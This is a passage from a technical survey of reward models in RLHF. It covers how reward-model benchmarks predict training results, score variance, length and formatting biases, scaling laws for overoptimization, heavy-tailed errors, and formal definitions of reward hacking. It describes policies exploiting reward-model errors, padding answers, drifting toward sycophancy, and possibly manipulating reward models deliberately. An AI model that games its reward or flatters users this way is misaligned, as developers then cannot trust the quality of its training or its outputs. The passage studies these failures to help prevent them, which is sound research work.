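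RewardBench 2 scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks, with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies about as good as one trained with direct preference optimization, which averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement because they were built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than use the top model itself.

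### Correct rankings with too little spread

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their spread. For each prompt, training makes responses that score above the policy's average more likely and the others less likely. If the reward model gives the policy's typical responses nearly the same score, the policy learns very slowly, even if the reward model ranks those responses perfectly.

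Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often, and A is the best and D the worst. A simple update changes the log-probability of each response $y$, before rescaling, by

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $\bar r$ is the average score.

| Response | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.1 |
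| C | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.000125 | 0.25 |
| Probability of A after one update | 25.1% | 29.5% |

The spread-out model ranks B and C incorrectly, but the policy still learns to write A much faster with it than with the flat model. Multiplying the flat model's scores by 50 would fix this example. With many prompts, though, a factor large enough for those with flat scores could make the rewards on other prompts overwhelm the KL penalty.

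Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average variance of its responses' scores})^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The minimum applies to true quality as well as to the proxy score, however accurate the reward model is. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to all others can improve a policy that sometimes writes that response, but not one that almost never does.

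To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models and used a separate gold reward model to measure true quality. They varied how many of the reward models' training comparisons involved the policy's own responses (on-policy data). They also made a flattened copy of the gold model that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together. The table shows some of the reward models, with all scores on a common scale.

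| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy model worked better than training on the gold model. But accuracy still matters. With longer training, true quality leveled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall.

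After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the deliberately flattened one, so accuracy is probably not harmful in general. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

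Later experiments also found that a reward model's performance in best-of-n is a poor guide to its performance in reinforcement learning. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but two soon made the policy worse in reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. RewardBench 2 scores predicted the improvement less well than accuracy on the policy's training prompts.

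One reason is that some errors do little harm. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but scores both below the policy's average, training will usually make the bad one less likely anyway. Some errors even help, because underrating a mediocre response that the policy writes often can keep the policy from getting stuck on it. Shang and colleagues devised an accuracy measure that ignores the first kind of error. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

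These results suggest testing the reward model on responses from the policy it will train. Developers can sample about ten responses to each of several hundred training prompts, measure how much the scores vary within each prompt, and have people compare some pairs of responses.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

An overall accuracy figure can hide a preference for superficial features. To detect one, developers write pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, such as length or the use of headings and lists. RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, combines this idea with correctness. In its easy pairs, the correct response is also the longer or more heavily formatted one. In the normal pairs, both have the same style, and in the hard pairs, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists these results:

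| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The Gemma-based model does worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so style often outweighs correctness in its scores. The newest models do much better, which shows that this is avoidable, at least for the kinds of style the benchmark covers.

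Testing for sycophancy takes more care because it requires changing the prompt. A developer might write a factual question in two versions, one neutral and one in which the user states a wrong answer. For each version, the developer measures how far the correct answer scores above the wrong one, then compares these gaps rather than the raw scores. If the gap is 2 points after the neutral prompt and only 0.5 points after the other, agreeing with the user is worth 1.5 points.

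The two answers in a pair may also differ in ways their writer didn't intend. For example, a longer answer may also be clearer, and so deserve a higher score. Human judgments of the same pairs show how large a difference in score is reasonable.

### Searching every one-word answer

Matched pairs test only for problems that someone has thought of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected problems by having ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

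Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one based on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder," while the one based on Meta's Llama 3.2 favored "freedom." The Gemma model's lowest scores went mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's mainly to fragments of computer code. Both gave extremely low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. For example, the Llama model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists." The researchers suspect that the models learn to penalize such words because the words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data.

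The search also showed that the models tended to give common words higher scores. Positive words are common in English, which could explain some of this effect, but it remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question, after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Few users want one-word answers, so these rankings are best treated as clues to test with full responses. However, the researchers found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens with an optimization method.

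### Preferences inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used word lists from psychology to compare reward models on 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills," relatively higher, while Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "friends." The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

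The researchers then trained reward models from both base models on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. It took around 100,000 comparisons or more to mostly remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even that wasn't enough for models based on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned further toward relationships than Gemma. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed sharply after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

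These preferences complicate Malik and colleagues' advice to build the reward model and policy from the same base. If both start with the same preference, the reward model's scores and the KL penalty may not correct it. One way to detect this is to train a second reward model from a different base on the same comparisons and look for prompts on which the two reward models disagree.

### Responses no policy has written yet

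All these tests use existing responses, but training produces new ones. The tests can also miss errors on responses the current policy can already write, because those errors may be too rare. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in 10,000. A test with 7,500 responses has a 47% chance of including no overrated responses, while a training run that scores a million would encounter about 100 and make the policy more likely to write such responses.

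Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified policy, that a reward model's errors on sufficiently rare responses have almost no effect over a limited period of training. But the responses must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the guarantee is of little use for long runs.

Reward models are harder to test on entirely new kinds of responses. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tested existing reward models on long research reports, which are very different from the chatbot answers most of these models were trained to score. One 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 scored between 0% and 39% across the benchmark's measures. Nobody could have measured this weakness before there were research reports to score. Testing every possible response in advance is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion answers of just two tokens.

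Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) cautions that its reward model calibration results apply only within the range of scores tested. Reinforcement learning is designed to raise scores, and once they exceed that range, developers need new human judgments to know whether higher-scoring responses are better.

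## How far to optimize against the score

Developers can't collect new judgments after every update, so for long stretches they optimize the policy against a reward model that doesn't change. The score keeps rising, but at some point true quality usually levels off or falls. Several experiments have measured where that happens, and theory partly explains why.

### The objective and its exact solution

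The shares in the gymnastics example came from an exact solution to the training objective. For a prompt $x$, training tries to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the average score minus the KL penalty, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

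where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the second equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the first gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

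*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the scores as evidence that shifts probability between responses. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points above all the others. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy writes that response about once in 18,000 attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes it 99.8% of the time. If the high score is a mistake, it does almost no harm when $\beta = 0.5$ but ruins the policy when $\beta = 0.1$.

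Training in practice only approaches this solution, so $\beta$ alone doesn't determine how far a policy has moved at a given point in training. Researchers therefore usually plot quality against the KL divergence rather than $\beta$.

### What best-of-n costs in KL divergence

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses from the reference policy, optimizes against the score without training. The standard formula for its KL divergence is

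$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$ nats. The derivation starts by assigning each possible response its percentile $u$ in the reward model's ranking, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula.

The derivation assumes that the $n$ draws are all different. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other kinds of models. If a policy can write only two responses, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. For longer text the formula is accurate.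 If no response has a probability above one in 100,000, the error at $n = 16$ is less than 0.005 nats, by Beirami and colleagues' bound on the error.

The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, so doubling a large $n$ adds only about 0.69 nats. Choosing from 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.

### The experiment that measured overoptimization

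Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

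The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The researchers fitted the coefficients to their measurements. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ or $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Neither is the penalty strength $\beta$.

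Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using only results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}} d$, so

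$$d^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d - \beta_{\text{RL}}$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*$$

With the invented values $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or picking the best of about 147 responses.

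| Responses to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing the response that the reward model scores highest out of 16 gives 90% of the best possible gain, but choosing the same way from 60,000 loses a third of that gain.

With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.5$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats.

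Under both formulas, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. A developer who stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence gets 75% of the best gain with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. At four times the ideal divergence, best-of-n has lost the whole gain and reinforcement learning keeps 61%. These percentages are the same for all positive coefficients, so a developer who isn't sure where the peak is should stop early rather than late.

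### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size that the researchers could predict the peaks. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the policy, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't help it at all.

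Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the new policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also assumed that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may fail for models that are.

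The peak measured in nats for one optimization method doesn't apply to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, probably because many of its changes to the policy are unrelated to the score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

Surprisingly, changing the strength of the KL penalty affected how far the policy moved, but not its gold score at a given KL divergence. In this experiment the penalty acted only as early stopping, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty is still the most common protection for policies trained on a reward model, but that it also limits how much a policy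 can learn.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

The amount of data the reward model has seen and the distance the policy may move both limit how much the policy can improve, so increasing one is wasted when the other is small.

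Their proof uses a simplified world in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. In this world no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part of the proof about the KL budget starts from a policy that doesn't favor better responses, so its responses are average. To improve, it has to write excellent responses more often, and these are rare. On a bell curve, a response $t$ standard deviations above average has a probability of very roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so concentrating on such responses requires a KL divergence of about $t^2/2$ nats. A budget of $K$ nats therefore allows an improvement of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations.

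The data limits how much the policy can improve because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses. They give no information about any other response, so the best estimate of its quality is the average. At most about $2pM$ of the compared responses are possible answers to the current prompt. Even with a perfect ranking of these, the policy could only pick the best one, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above average.

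Suppose that $p = 1$ and the KL budget is too large to matter. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 20{,}001} \approx 4.45\,\sigma \quad\text{to}\quad \sigma\sqrt{2\ln 200{,}001} \approx 4.94\,\sigma$$

an increase of about 11% for ten times the data. Doubling the original ceiling would take some 80 quadrillion comparisons. If the budget is only 2 nats, the ceiling is 2 standard deviations in both cases. Data is worth more when less of it applies to any one prompt. With $p = 0.001$, the same tenfold increase raises the ceiling by 32%.

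To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then varied the number of responses each proxy chose among, up to 8,192 for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

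This is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the formula explained 95% to 96%, and plain $\ln M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The fitted curves also have a free starting level, so the 11% applies to the theoretical ceiling and doesn't predict how much a particular reward model will improve.

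The theory also leaves out generalization. In the proof, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but in the experiment the proxies still helped on new responses to new prompts. The bound may therefore have the right shape for a reason other than the one in the proof. The researchers only chose or reweighted existing responses, and nobody has yet tested the formula on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or with human judgments.

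### Selecting for errors

The ceiling in this theory levels off but never falls, so explaining why true quality gets worse requires looking at the reward model's errors.

Some errors do no harm. Adding the same amount to every score, for example, doesn't change the ranking, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Random errors that have nothing to do with quality are more costly. Choosing the highest score then favors responses that are good and also responses that got lucky. If quality and error both follow bell curves and average zero, the expected true quality of a response with score $s$ is

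$$s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, half of any increase in the score is real, so the policy still improves, but by less than the score increases. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that such noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but not why it eventually falls.

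The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the policy writing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. This works until the policy writes answers longer than any that raters saw. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, they saw optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

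Stronger optimization also makes rare errors matter more. On average, best-of-16 keeps a response at about the 94th percentile of the reward model's ranking, and best-of-1,000 keeps one at the 99.9th. Suppose a reward model ranks almost all responses perfectly but gives its highest scores to one terrible response in every 1,000. Let the quality of ordinary responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the terrible ones have a quality of −3.

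| Responses to choose from | Chance of choosing a terrible one | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.71 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and it would get an almost perfect score on an ordinary accuracy test. A reward model that would do badly on such a test can also work well in optimization. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculated how different patterns of error affect the trade-off between quality and KL divergence. A reward model that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly and misjudged the rest came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

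Researchers disagree about how common the downturn is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls it a structural guarantee whenever training optimizes a simplified measure of what people want. That is too strong, because a measure can be imperfect only in the harmless ways described above. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a more limited result for best-of-n and similar methods. Under general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or turn once. If quality has risen and then clearly started to fall, it won't rise again, so a developer can stop looking for a higher peak.

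The pattern also appears when quality is measured against known answers instead of a gold reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n first improved and then reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as n grew. Using reward models that reason before judging doesn't necessarily prevent this. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which such models did better on validation tests than those that answered directly, but often lost this advantage once a policy was trained against them.

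### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

The KL penalty limits the damage from errors only if extreme scores are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when they aren't because the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is a common example of a heavy-tailed distribution, while human height is light-tailed.

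Suppose the chance that the reference policy writes a response scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed, and that the extreme scores are all errors. A policy could behave exactly like the reference policy 99% of the time and write responses scoring above 1,000 the other 1%. This would raise its average score by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15 nats. If it instead wrote responses scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts, the average score would rise by just as much, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0024 nats. By going further into the tail, the policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence, while nearly all its responses stay the same and true quality doesn't improve.

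This fails with a light tail, because high-scoring responses become rare faster than their scores rise. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that scored above 1,000 on just 1% of its responses would have to diverge from the reference policy by about 5,000 nats. The formula for the exact solution to the training objective also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, is infinite however large $\beta$ is.

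Existing reward models probably don't have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But a search can't cover all possible text, and a score based on something like trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed, could behave very differently.

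If reward model errors are light-tailed, though, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa's group proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They conclude that the errors were probably not independent. In the example with one terrible response in 1,000, the errors depend on quality, and true quality falls because the overrated responses are also the bad ones.

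A reward model's errors can mislead even if they average out to zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scores very good and very bad responses exactly but adds large random errors to the scores of middling ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores doesn't lead to the very good ones.

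### When a proxy can't be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a reward model can be simpler than people's real preferences but never misleading. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because switching to a set with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the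 owner would prefer those two rooms cleaned.

Language models sample their responses, so their policies are stochastic. When all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives them all the same reward or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Allowing only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't change this. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies do exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, but training adjusts probabilities continuously, so the policies it can produce don't form a finite set.

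A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still misrank policies that choose between responses at random, because a policy's average score depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as on their order. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2, which is the correct order. A policy that always writes the middle response averages 1 in true quality and 1.5 in reward model score. A policy that writes the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% averages 1.2 on both. The first policy therefore gets the higher score, although the second is better.

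This example also shows how strict the definition is, because neither best-of-n nor the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective would go wrong with this reward model on this prompt. Both shift probability toward higher-ranked responses. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding definition. It considers proxies that correlate with true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and counts one as hackable only if the policy that optimizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that this makes the reference policy's true reward the threshold. By this standard, a policy that has passed its peak true reward but is still above the reference policy does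 not count as reward hacking, even though its developers would have done better to stop sooner.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it still overoptimizes, along with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths each, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with those in the dataset.

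With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, models often performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest models got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fit them about equally well. Developers couldn't have found the peak from the usual training statistics, because neither the loss nor the accuracy on comparisons was closely related to the win rate.

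These methods don't use a reward model to score new responses during training, so the cause must be somewhat different. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contains one judgment that A is better than B and one that B is better than A. The loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If the two started out equally likely, a policy that writes each half the time satisfies this, but so does one that almost always writes C, which nobody has judged. In tests on a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, while the probability of the preferred and rejected sequences fell.

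## Biases in human feedback that optimization amplifies

Training can make a policy worse even if the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly. If raters tend to choose longer answers, or answers that agree with them, an accurate reward model gives those answers higher scores. Optimization can then turn a mild tendency in the raters into a strong one in the policy. Real reward models also exaggerate some of the raters' preferences and add others that the raters don't have. The remedy depends on whether a bias came from the raters, the reward model or both.

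### How much of the early gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack Exchange), and dialogues written and labeled by a program (RLCD). Training made responses longer in all three cases, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens. They then grouped responses of nearly equal length and measured how much the score rose within each group. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length.

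| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Training comparisons won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

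A reward for length alone did about as well as a learned reward model. The win rates came from AlpacaFarm's simulated raters, which lean toward longer answers. That bias can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-only policy but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers. The models were also small, and their reward models were weak. In OpenAI's summarization project, most of the advantage remained after controlling for length.

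The last two rows of the table show a mild preference for longer responses in the data and a strong one in the reward models. A reward model that learns little besides length will score the longer response higher nearly every time, even if raters chose it only 56% of the time. Optimization then amplifies even a small difference in score. A 56% preference corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.23. At the penalty strength of 0.04 that Singhal's group used, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 300.

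Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often had mixed results. On Stack Exchange, it removed the correlation between length and reward, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it produced a reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

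Formatting is a clearer case of a preference that people actually have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses, exaggerating one feature at a time, then compared four reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, but on more than half the pairs for jargon and for vague claims. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

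### What length corrections achieve now

Some corrections for length bias barely reduce it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the correlation between an ordinary reward model's scores and response length was 0.533, and the most effective method tested lowered it to 0.468.

Other corrections go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to grade-school math problems. Each pair had an incorrect answer and a correct one that was either about as long or nearly three times as long. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was longer, and sometimes preferred the short incorrect one.

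The researchers corrected both errors by editing the reward model's hidden state $h$. They averaged the hidden states for wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. Replacing $h$ with

$$h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along that direction, and the last layer then computes the score as usual. In a test that chose the best of 64 responses to math problems, the average correlation between length and score for the same prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

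Length bias needs to be measured within each prompt, because best-of-n and policy training compare responses to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested an earlier correction that fits one curve of score against length across all prompts. It cut the average correlation over the pooled responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter responses, three of them with a stronger bias than they had started with.

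A correction can also replace one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence unchanged. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up words, and reward models already tend to give them lower scores. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature.

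### What people prefer when the user is wrong

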